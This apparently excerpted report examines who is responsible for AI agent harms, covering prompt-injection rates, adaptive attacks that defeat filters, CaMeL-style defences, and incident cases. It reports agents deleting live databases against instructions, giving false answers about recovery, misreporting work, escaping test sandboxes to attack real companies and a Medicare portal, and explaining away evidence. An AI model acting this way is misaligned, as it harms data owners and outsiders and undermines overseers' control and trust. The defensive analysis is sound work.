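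Invented software packages are among the best-measured hallucinations. Programs rely on packages, pieces of code that programmers download by name from public collections. If a model invents a name, an attacker can register it for a malicious package, which a coding agent might then install. Spracklen and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, had 16 models write 576,000 samples of code in Python and JavaScript. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. The models produced 205,474 different invented names.

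Those models are several generations old, so the rates are no guide to current models, but the fourfold gap is another sign that the provider's choices matter. When the researchers repeated prompts that had produced an invented name, 43% of the names came back in all ten repetitions. This repetition helps attackers, who need to know in advance which name to register. Fine-tuning sharply reduced the number of invented names but also made the models' code worse. A deployer can more simply check each name against a list of trusted packages before installing anything.

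False reports of completed work are harder to catch from outside, but training seems to have reduced them a lot. According to Digital Applied (2026), the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gives a rate of 4.6% for dishonest summaries of code, against 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. The measure is Anthropic's own, and the models differ in size and price as well as training. Even so, a deployer whose agent misreports most of its work needs very different checks from one whose agent does so one time in twenty. The problem hasn't gone away. When Anthropic examined more than a million of Opus 5's training transcripts, it found a surprising number in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

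### What a provider can fairly be asked to do

Prompt injection succeeds at very different rates against models from different companies, so vulnerability to it isn't simply a fact about language models, though vendors sometimes imply that it is. When the same attacks succeed 44% of the time against one provider's model and 2% of the time against a competitor's, the first provider can't plausibly say that nothing more was possible. The exact ratio depends on the test, and Anthropic selected that one, but the competition had already found large differences, and its participants didn't know which model they were attacking.

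A model with a low attack rate could still be less useful in ways that these tests don't measure. If it ignored every instruction in a document, it would be immune to indirect injection, but it couldn't follow a project's setup guide when a programmer wanted it to. Willison gives the example of a malicious package whose documentation tells the agent to download some model files before running the tests. The request looks like thousands of honest ones. Whether the agent should comply depends on who wrote the package, and the text alone may not reveal that. Training the model to better tell instructions from data therefore wouldn't settle whether it should comply.

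Providers differ in how they describe the remaining risk. OpenAI doubts that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection. Anthropic's Boris Cherny has called Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully", and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* went further because no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic got that result with extra safeguards switched on. Without them, the same attacks worked in 3.70% of attempts. Anthropic never runs the product it tested, Claude Cowork, without some safeguards around the model, which suggests it doesn't think training is enough. Dziemian and colleagues likewise call for defences in both the model and the surrounding system.

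It is therefore reasonable to expect a provider to keep lowering the rate, but not to promise that it will reach zero. A retailer that handles thousands of routine emails has an obvious reason to choose a small model, which costs less but may be less robust. In the 2025 competition, Anthropic's smallest model, Haiku 4.5, gave way more than twice as often as Opus 4.5, and the less capable versions of GPT-5.6 were also less robust. With Haiku 5.5, that trade-off may be shrinking, according to *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026).

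A retailer that knowingly picks a cheaper, weaker model takes on some responsibility for the result, but it can only choose knowingly if it has the figures. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 had no measure of how its defences hold up under sustained attack. Promptfoo, a testing company, found that jailbreaks of that model succeeded 4.3% of the time at baseline and 78.5% of the time over several turns. Anthropic's card gives a rate for repeated injection attempts against GPT-5.6, but Anthropic competes with OpenAI for customers. The Gray Swan competition may provide more neutral comparisons. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it ran repeatedly up to August 2026 and has led to a public bounty for attacks on finished agent products.

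## Experiments on the surrounding system: how far deployers can contain the flaws

A deployer controls what text reaches the model and what the model's output can trigger. It can try to detect or discourage attacks with filters and prompt warnings. It can also limit what a hijacked model can do, through restricted privileges, approval steps and a barrier between untrusted text and the power to act. Vendors often recommend both in the same list, but in experiments the limits have held up much better than the filters and warnings.

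### Filters and warnings against attackers who adapt

Developers usually test a filter on a fixed collection of known attacks, but a real attacker can keep rewriting the text until it gets through. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against such attackers. The researchers, several of whom work for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, mostly used programs that propose attack texts, score the results, keep the best and revise them. They also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants. These are the results of the automated attacks on seven defences that a deployer could install against prompt injection.

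| Defence | Method | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Over 95% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate classifier looks for attacks | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | A separate classifier looks for attacks | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model again on a harmless task and flags tool calls that recur | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

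On the fixed attacks, success rates against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had been as low as 1%. On a subset of scenarios where the researchers compared automated search with human contestants, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while the contestants collectively succeeded every time.

Three of the 12 defences train the model itself, and attacks on these three succeeded at least 96% of the time. This is compatible with the large differences between models in the previous section, because the three methods trained models on attacks prepared in advance. Nasr and colleagues argue that training gives meaningful robustness only if it includes searching for new attacks along the way.

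These attackers had plenty of computing power and could see how confident a classifier was when they attacked it, advantages that the retailer's attacker would lack. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a more limited attacker, which didn't know which defence it faced, learned only whether its attempts had worked, and had six rounds to improve them. The tests took place mainly in AgentDojo, a simulated environment where agents carry out tasks involving bank accounts, chat channels and travel bookings, and come across planted text as they work.

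Even this attacker got past the filters fairly often. When the agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old and vulnerable model, PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but let through 28.0% of the adaptive ones. PIGuard and Protect AI's filter also removed harmless text that the agents needed, which cut the share of ordinary tasks they completed by a quarter to a half. Choosing a more robust model helped more than adding a filter. With no defence, adaptive attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded less than 3% of the time in every category of task.

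Filters did worst when the user let the material the agent would read determine its actions, as in "Please do all the tasks I have on my TODO list". With PIGuard installed, 54.2% of attacks on such tasks succeeded, compared with 17.3% when the user had specified everything. A filter flags text that resembles an instruction, but on a to-do list the attacker's text can pass as one more item. The retailer's assistant faces a similar problem because its job is to handle whatever an email asks for.

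Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors worth having because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attackers. But a retailer would be making a mistake if it gave its assistant wider access to customer records because it had installed a filter.

### How CaMeL fixes the plan first

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, doesn't depend on recognising attacks. It fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written, much as a database fixes the structure of a parameterised query before it receives the typed text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give an example in which the agent has to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him a message. The plan is a short program, roughly like this:

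```
messages = read_channel("general")
address = quarantined_model("Find Bob's email address", messages)
send_message(address, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

A privileged model writes the program. It receives the user's request but never the contents of the channel. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line. It fetches the messages and gives them to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value, in this case an email address. The interpreter stores the address without passing it to the privileged model.

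If one of the messages contains an instruction to delete files, nothing happens, because no line of the program deletes files. Willison had proposed this division between two models in 2023, but hidden text can still get the quarantined model to return the attacker's address, and the program would then send Bob's message there.

CaMeL addresses this by tagging each value with where it came from and who may read it. The tags pass to anything computed from that value. Nikolaou and colleagues, who extend CaMeL, rank origins from most to least trusted and give a computed value the least trusted origin among its inputs:

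$$\text{origin}(f(x, y)) = \max(\text{origin}(x), \text{origin}(y))$$

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that someone has written for that tool. The policy checks the arguments and their tags, then allows or refuses the call. For example, it can block messages to any address that came from the channel, no matter who wrote the text containing the address.

However, Bob's real address came from the channel too, so this policy blocks the legitimate request as well as the attack. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a compromise in which the system sends the message if the user already trusts the address and otherwise asks for approval. Willison welcomes CaMeL as the first credible defence that doesn't rely on adding more AI, but worries about requiring ordinary users to think about security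 policies.

### What CaMeL blocks and what it costs

*SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a competing system, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw's own looser design completed 59 but let some attacks through. CaMeL's code had to be adapted for the comparison, which may have put it at a disadvantage. But Ma and colleagues found a similar trade-off. Of the ten defences they tested, CaMeL was the most effective overall, but it also reduced ordinary task completion the most on four of the five models.

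*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives a more favourable account of CaMeL, saying that it stops nearly all the AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance. The accounts may differ partly because some testers switched on CaMeL's policies and others didn't. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, report that switching them on halves the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks that CaMeL completes.

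A perfect security score can also mean that the agent hardly works. *CapLite* (2026) tests CaMeL on small models that a deployer could run cheaply. With one of them, Granite-4.2-8B, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed fewer than 10% of its tasks.

CaMeL's guarantee covers which actions the agent takes, but not whether its information is true. According to the formal analysis in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), an injection into an agent with a fixed plan can't add a tool call, but it can make an answer wrong, and the plan then uses that answer. Good policies can stop some of these attacks. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tests attacks that plant misleading data, and CaMeL let 23.1% of them through in its normal mode and none in its strict mode. Every other defence tested let through at least 22.2%. According to the paper,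 however, complete policies are much harder to write for real systems than for a benchmark.

The tags can also fail. Garby and colleagues describe a program that starts with a public variable and changes it only if a customer's bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips the change, so CaMeL never marks the variable as secret, even though the unchanged value reveals that the balance is high. They built an alternative with computer-checked proofs that its tracking has no such gap. It resisted attacks in all but two of 1,296 runs on the banking tasks, and completed about as many ordinary tasks as CaMeL does without its policies.

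A fixed plan gives less protection against mistakes that involve no attacker, because the privileged model can write a bad plan by itself. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore check the plan against written rules before any tool runs. One rule forbids the agent to disconnect a computer from the network without approval from the incident response team. If some path through the plan breaks a rule, the checker returns that path and the model tries to repair the plan. The retailer could use the same method to require that a refund take place before any message confirming it. That would work only if the agent sent confirmations through a separate function, since the checker can't determine whether a freely written email confirms a refund.

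### Six design patterns and the usefulness they give up

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that anyone can make a general-purpose agent reliably safe with current models. The researchers, from IBM, Google, ETH Zurich and elsewhere, recommend building narrower agents in which untrusted text the agent has read cannot trigger any consequential action. They describe six ways to do this.

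| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Any request the designers didn't foresee |
| Plan then execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads outside data | Choosing the next step from what it finds |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Tasks that don't divide into independent parts |
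| Dual LLM | One model plans with tools, and another reads untrusted text without them | Planning that responds to what the text says |
| Code then execute | The model writes a whole program in advance, as in CaMeL | Steps that nobody could specify beforehand |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's message before the model writes its reply | Replies that address the details of the message |

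The patterns also leave different parts of a task exposed. If an agent plans to email today's calendar to the user's boss, hidden text in the calendar can't change the recipient, but it can change what the email says.

Planning first would not protect the retailer's support assistant if the plan came from the customer's email. CaMeL and plan-then-execute both depend on the person making the request being honest, and here that person is the attacker. The action selector suits this case better. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest it, along with context minimisation, for a furniture shop's chatbot.

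The retailer could limit the model to five outputs: send tracking details, start a return, request a refund, explain how to change a password, or pass the email to an employee. The model reads the complaint about the late parcel and the hidden demand for another customer's address, then returns one of the five. The retailer's software finds the sender's account, carries out the action and sends a standard reply to the email address on that account. The model never receives customer records or sends messages. At worst, the hidden text makes it choose the wrong action for the attacker's own account.

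This design also prevents the false refund message, because the software can send the standard confirmation only after the payment system reports success. The model can still pick the wrong action, so the retailer would want a limit on automatic refunds. The design is also less flexible, so a customer who writes that the parcel is late, the driver was rude and the delivery address has changed will get an unhelpful standard reply or have to wait for an employee.

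*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) later adapted CaMeL to the harder task of operating a computer through its screen. The planner can't see the screen, so it has to prepare for every situation in advance. Plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four on AgentDojo. The agents retained up to 57% of the performance of leading models without this restriction. Hidden instructions couldn't add steps to the plan, but a fake cookie notice in an advertisement could send the agent down a branch that the attacker preferred.

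Most of these designs handle open-ended errands poorly. In *AgentDyn* (2026), a set of such errands, every defence tested on GPT-4o sharply reduced the agent's usefulness. Ma and colleagues ran two newer designs on the same errands with GPT-4o-mini. An undefended agent completed 46.7% of them. With Progent, which restricts tool calls to those that fit the user's request, it completed 6.7%. With ROPE, which accepts a sensitive value such as a payee only if it traces back to the user, it completed 43.3%, and adaptive attacks succeeded 2.9% of the time. This is promising, but ROPE's developers include four of the six researchers behind *AutoDojo*, and ROPE reduced task completion more with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

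### What developers have built in practice

Products on sale differ widely in how well they contain a hijacked model. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) compares seven clients, which are applications that connect a model to tools through the Model Context Protocol. It focuses on tool poisoning, in which an attacker hides instructions in the description a model reads to learn how to use a tool.

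Based on published reports, they rated the risk as low to medium for Claude Desktop and Claude Code, medium for Google's Gemini CLI, medium to high for Cursor and Continue, and high for Cline. The risk for Langflow, where users assemble many of the safeguards themselves, ranged from low to high. In their own tests, Claude Desktop had strong safeguards, while Cursor was highly susceptible to several kinds of poisoning.

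The clients from Anthropic and Google, which also train models, mostly received better ratings than clients from companies that build on other firms' models. Because the clients ran on different models, it is unclear whether the better ratings reflect safer software or the models themselves. The ratings are also rather subjective. Huang and colleagues count a history of severe vulnerabilities against a product, yet they rate Claude Code as low to medium risk despite reports that attackers could run code through it.

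Several of the clients rely on the user to approve risky actions. Cursor normally shows each terminal command and waits for a click, but Huang and colleagues note that users get tired of clicking and approve commands in batches. An attacker may also be able to hide part of a command from view. A product can therefore require approval and still block very few risky actions.

Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) found in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* that developers relied on users in much the same way. The IBM researchers carried out authorised attacks on two proprietary agent products in 2025. The first product analysed bug reports on GitHub and proposed repairs once a developer using it had tagged a report. Its makers told the researchers that a user who applied the tag was "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". But an attacker could write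 instructions in a bug report that the agent could read but that didn't show on the page, so the user was consenting to something they couldn't see.

The makers had also restricted the agent to a list of approved commands. Some of those commands could launch others, and the researchers used them to take control of the container, the supposedly isolated environment where the agent ran. From there they could reach stored copies of other customers' code.

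The second product let customers design their own agents and run them on the supplier's servers. Its makers had imposed few restrictions because they assumed customers would add safeguards before putting an agent to real use. When the researchers asked an agent for code that would give them remote control of the server, the model flagged the code as potentially unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. A separate feature let customers run code without using the model, so better safety training would not have protected the server.

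### Who is able to build the limits

These mistakes support the view that deployers have duties of their own. Blocking unnecessary network connections and isolating a container are ordinary security measures that require no access to a model's weights. The makers of the GitHub assistant ran openly available models on their own infrastructure, so no model provider prevented them from taking these precautions. Most companies that can build a support assistant could also use the action selector. It is fair to ask a retailer why it instead chose the riskier design of letting a model read strangers' emails and search every customer's record.

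The more flexible designs demand much more skill. Specialists at Google DeepMind built CaMeL, and Garby and colleagues still found ways it could leak information. Foerster and colleagues say making their version useful took as much engineering as earlier systems for controlling a computer had required. IBM tested two products from developers with stricter coding standards and security reviews than most open-source projects have. Two tests can't show how common such failures are, but they give little reason to expect a small retailer to do better on its own.

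Some deployers also lack the necessary access. A company that buys a finished assistant can't divide it into a planner and a quarantined reader. Customers of the second product that IBM tested could write careful agents, but they couldn't repair the supplier's container, which kept data from one session to the next and allowed unrestricted outside connections. The supplier assumed that customers would add the safeguards, which was unreasonable for those two faults.

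A model provider or agent platform can build the interpreter, tags and isolation once, have specialists check them, and turn them on by default for every customer. The retailer would still have to write the policies, because only it knows what its assistant is for. AWS's comparison with SQL injection would be fairer to its customers if agent platforms supplied an equivalent of parameterised queries, although customers who used it would have to accept an assistant that completes fewer tasks without help.

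## Case reports of harmful agent actions with no attacker

Vendors' frameworks give little attention to agents that do damage when nobody is attacking them. Several such accidents became public between July 2025 and September 2026, and the companies involved had to explain who was at fault. Each accident had at least two causes: a model did something it shouldn't have, and the system around it allowed the action. An experimenter can remove one cause and rerun the test, but after an accident people usually have to guess what would have happened without that cause. Anthropic did replay some of its own accidents.

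### Replit's agent and the code freeze

Replit sells an AI coding agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was using it on a project with a live database. He had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent should change nothing, but it deleted the database. According to SFist (2025), it also disregarded a direction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

The agent then wrongly said that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data himself. The deletion was an unsafe tool call. The answer about rollback was false information, and Lemkin could have lost his data if he had believed it. Replit's documentation, which The Stack quotes, described rollback as covering database changes, so there was reason to doubt the agent's answer.

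Some accounts make the incident sound worse than it was. An entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), lists permanent data loss, but Lemkin recovered the data. The entry also states that the agent fabricated data to cover up its error. Fabricating data is a serious fault, but it doesn't establish that the agent was trying to hide the error.

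Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and offered Lemkin a refund. In the posts that SFist and Fortune quote, Masad blamed neither Lemkin nor whoever trained the model. Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system, and started work on a planning-only mode that lets customers discuss changes with the agent without risking live code.

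These are all application-layer controls. Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction, so it worked only if the model followed it. If the development and live databases had been separate, an agent working in development could have ignored the freeze without reaching the live data. Separation wouldn't have stopped the agent from giving a false answer about rollback, but a customer with a reliable rollback function has less need to ask the agent.

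### Amazon's Kiro outage

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, failed in one of Amazon's 39 cloud regions. The interruption lasted 13 hours, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. The Financial Times, citing four unnamed people, reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, resolve a problem, and that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". TechRadar quotes one of the four as calling the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

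Amazon disputed this account in a statement to CRN (*AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*), attributing the event to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before taking any action. Amazon also argued, in a passage quoted by TechTarget, that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action.

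Amazon is right that a narrower role would have prevented the outage, whatever Kiro's model proposed. But the agent's mistake was also a cause, because an engineer with the same excessive permissions who repaired the environment without deleting it would have caused no outage. As Gizmodo points out, a person could have made the same mistake, but in this case an agent made it.

If Kiro by default requests approval before acting, either someone approved the deletion or someone had configured Kiro not to request approval. The Financial Times' source said engineers let the agent work "without intervention", which suggests the second.

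Amazon built the agent, employed the engineer and ran the service, so "user error" only moves the fault from one part of Amazon to another. The phrase matters more to outside customers who buy Kiro, because they could reasonably infer that Amazon would consider a similar accident their fault. Amazon had also encouraged its own staff to use the tool, with a goal of 80% weekly use, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. An employer that sets such a target has a duty to check what access its engineers give the agent. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

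### PocketOS and its three suppliers

PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car rental companies. In April 2026, it was using Cursor's coding agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent encountered a credential mismatch during a routine task in a staging environment, where developers try out changes. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. The volume held the live database and its backups, and the deletion erased both in nine seconds.

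OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage after the deletion. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the agent had instructions not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless somebody explicitly asked for them. PocketOS eventually recovered the data, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*.

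All four companies had some part in the accident. Anthropic's model produced the deletion request, and Cursor's software didn't block it. Railway's system carried out the request without requiring confirmation, and kept the backups on the same volume as the original data. PocketOS had left an access token where the agent could find it, although The Verge reports that the company hadn't realised how much access the token gave.

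In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane, 2026), PocketOS's founder blamed "systemic failures across two heavily-marketed vendors". In his summary of the events, he mainly blamed Cursor's agent and Railway's interface. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, he gave these surrounding systems more weight than the model's decision.

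As a customer, Crane had an interest in blaming his suppliers, but his criticism of Railway is persuasive. Railway had been promoting coding agents to its customers, so it could expect that an agent would eventually send a destructive request by mistake. It could have protected every customer at once by requiring a person to confirm deletions. PocketOS could have restricted its own token, but only if it understood what the token permitted. The Coalition for Secure AI's test of whose controls failed can't settle which of the four companies was responsible, because controls failed at all four.

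### Break-ins during security tests

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed accidents with agents they were running themselves. On 21 July, OpenAI reported that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The models were attempting ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and were "hyperfocused on finding a solution", according to an OpenAI statement quoted by Paubox. According to the sources in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, the intrusion lasted days, and OpenAI noticed only well after others had contained the threat and alerted the FBI.

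Anthropic then searched its own records and disclosed three break-ins in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July. It later found a fourth. All four happened in exercises where a Claude model had to find a piece of information hidden on a fictional organisation's computers. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but the test environment, which an outside company called Irregular had built, was misconfigured and left the connection open.

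Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched its fictional target's, copied user data and deleted an account. An internal research model entered an outside system and stopped after identifying the owner as a real company. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the exercise, but a second misconfiguration prevented this. After more failed attempts to quit, it broke into somebody else's machine.

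In July, Anthropic judged the first three cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (the model's tendency to act as its developers intend). The models' reasoning had described the systems they found as part of a simulation, and Anthropic considered this "arguably" reasonable.

Anthropic revised that conclusion in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It still named the misconfiguration as the immediate cause, but added misaligned behaviour as a second failure, which its pre-release tests had missed. It found that the models had reasoned in a biased way, explaining away evidence that the systems were real, and had pursued the task recklessly. Anthropic also conceded that in July it had relied too heavily on the models' statements about their own beliefs.

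### What changed when Anthropic replayed the incidents

Anthropic cut the recorded sessions at chosen points, changed part of the text, and let the same model continue. It could then test whether a clearer warning would have stopped the models.

| Model | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | None | Stopped in 0% of replays |
| Mythos 5 | Reminder of the permitted targets immediately before the next step | Stopped in 90% |
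| Mythos 5 | The same reminder three steps earlier | Stopped in 40% |
| Opus 4.7 | None | Continued to access the real company's system in about 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | Notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | Continued in about 23%, mostly only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | Explicit prohibition from the operator | Continued in 0% |
| Internal research model | Permission to end a broken exercise without penalty | Gave up within four steps of losing its target in 100% |

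Evidence without an instruction had much less effect on Mythos 5. When Anthropic added signs that the internet was real just before the model committed to publishing its package, its reasoning acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. But the model still went ahead about 45% of the time, as it had without the added evidence. Only an unambiguous statement that a system was on the public internet stopped it from publishing by the original route.

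The reminder's effect faded, which is another problem for deployers who rely on written instructions, because an agent may take hundreds of steps after reading its system prompt. The replay may exaggerate this problem, because Anthropic inserted the reminder after the model had already started on a harmful course. A clear rule at the beginning might have prevented that, and Anthropic thought that stating which systems were in scope would probably have kept the models off the internet.

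Anthropic also looked for a cause in training. It had made two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which was trained with exercises that rewarded it for accepting that a task was impossible. Employees found the other version more usable, and Anthropic released it after alignment tests showed only a small regression. Anthropic now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. In a later comparison, additional alignment exercises reduced the average score for biased reasoning to about 2.8, from about 4.1 for the released model, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst).

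This is direct evidence against assigning rogue actions to deployers alone, as Google's security framework does, because the behaviour improved after a provider changed the training, without any change by a deployer. But Anthropic couldn't identify a single root cause, and its newer models still misbehaved in simulated versions of the exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of those runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, since the test was designed to provoke such behaviour and the models were right when they concluded it was a simulation.

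### The Medicare portal

In OpenAI's other major incident, on 19 June 2026, an internal agent that the company had asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the government its review had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that the model lacked the safeguards on OpenAI's public products.

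OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing past training and test runs. It waited until 10 September to email Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. It sent the email to an inbox meant for tips from the public. Staff found it almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent. Both organisations were slow, but OpenAI accounted for 83 of the days between the breach and the first notice to the government.

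In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its response, and called the breach "a new kind of cyber incident". An agent breaking into a website during a research task is fairly new, but companies have long had to notify the owners of systems they have entered without permission. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the delay, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

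Services Australia's portal had a vulnerability, and repairing it earlier would have prevented this breach. But OpenAI, not Services Australia, chose to run an agent on the open internet without the usual safeguards, and there was no separate deployer to share responsibility for that choice.

### How far the accounts can be trusted

After the Replit and PocketOS deletions, journalists repeated the agents' own explanations. Tom's Hardware quotes the Replit agent as writing that it had "panicked instead of thinking". Crane called his agent's explanation a written confession. The Verge advised caution about details from the chatbot, and Anthropic's experiments support this. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might cause real harm, the model acknowledged the possibility in 13% of answers, but in 27% when told that the operators wouldn't read the reply. Opus 4.7 usually answered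 that it was authorised to enter the real company's system, but when asked who had authorised it, it conceded every time that it had no authorisation. An agent's explanation is therefore poor evidence of why it acted, even if it describes the action correctly.

The people and companies who reported these incidents have interests too. Lemkin and Crane were customers with complaints, Amazon was defending a product it sells, and Anthropic investigated its own models. Anthropic's account is more credible than most because its second version is less favourable to the company than the first. Anthropic also published the Mythos 5 transcript and agreed to give METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, wide access for an investigation. Amazon never published its internal report on the Kiro outage, so outsiders can't check which approvals, if any, the engineer had switched off.

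These cases don't show how common such accidents are. Estimating a rate for coding agents would also require counting the sessions in which an agent had dangerous access and did no harm. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs and found break-ins in six, or about one in 23,500. That isn't a rate for ordinary use, because the models had instructions to attack something and ran without the usual safeguards. The search also missed some relevant transcripts.

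### Which single change would have prevented the harm

In every case, the initial harm would have been prevented if the model had stopped at the right moment. The other changes in the table would have had to work despite the model's error. The answers are judgements based on the reported sequence of events, except for the warnings that Anthropic replayed.

| Case | Model's error | Missing or failed limit | Missing warning | Would one outside change have been enough? |
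|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Deleted live data during a freeze, then gave a false answer about recovery | Separation of development and live databases | Approval request before deletion | Separation would; an approval request probably would |
| Kiro | Deleted an environment to solve a problem | Narrower permissions | Review by a second engineer | Narrower permissions would; review probably would |
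| PocketOS | Deleted a volume against instructions | Token restricted to staging; separate backups | Confirmation by a person | A restricted token would; confirmation probably would; separate backups would only have sped up recovery |
| Hugging Face | Attacked an outside company to complete a test | Isolation that worked | Prompt alert to OpenAI | Working isolation would; an alert might have shortened the intrusion |
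| Anthropic's tests | Attacked outsiders despite signs that they were real | Isolation from the internet | Clear statement of permitted targets | Isolation would; a clear statement often would |
| Medicare portal | Broke into a website during research | Safeguards used in public products | Prompt alert to OpenAI | Uncertain |

In the PocketOS case, a confirmation step would have added little protection if the agent could complete it itself. A late warning can still help. Telling Services Australia about the breach in June would not have undone it, but the agency could have repaired its portal almost three months earlier.

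Anthropic tested how a safeguard from its coding product would have handled three of the break-ins. The safeguard checks each proposed action before it runs. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. Such a check therefore seems less dependable than removing access the agent doesn't need.

Some agents need internet access. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 an internet connection for a separate test, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), so an accidentally open connection can't explain the 17 unsanctioned actions that AAP attributes to the model. The Medicare agent also needed the internet to research medical spending, and a list of approved websites might well have included a government statistics portal. A deployer can't disconnect such an agent without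 ending the task, so more depends on the provider's training.

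## Theory and expert opinion on who should bear the cost

In most of the accidents just described, more than one company could have prevented the harm. That leaves open who should pay for precautions, and who should pay for the damage when they fail. When researchers reported flaws in AI products, vendors "almost universally" told them that the flaws weren't the vendors' problem, according to the researchers' article in Security Boulevard, *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026). The vendors accepted responsibility for the security of the model itself, but not for prompt injection. Both sides of the debate have stronger arguments than this.

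### Arguments for holding the provider responsible

Only the provider controls how the model is trained. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 120 studies on the security of models sold as online services and sets out who controls which part. The application's developer controls the code that combines instructions with outside text, but can't make the provider's model keep the two apart.

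If responsibility depends on control, the provider should be responsible for how well it trained the model. But training gives it only partial control, because it lowers the success rate of attacks without bringing it to zero. The argument therefore supports a duty to train the model as well as a competent provider can. It gives weaker support for making the provider pay for every injection that still succeeds.

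A second argument is that one improvement to the model reaches every customer, including those who have never heard of prompt injection. An expert surveyed in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compares this to social media, where individuals share false information but the platforms are "the best point of intervention". But the same improvement also has to suit every customer, including programmers who want a model to follow the setup guides it reads. Another expert in the survey, writing about bias, warns that a manufacturer held responsible for knife crime will end up making blunt knives. The analogy is imperfect, because strangers can't give a knife instructions and its owner can see how sharp it is. Still, anyone who asks for more robust training should take the lost usefulness into account.

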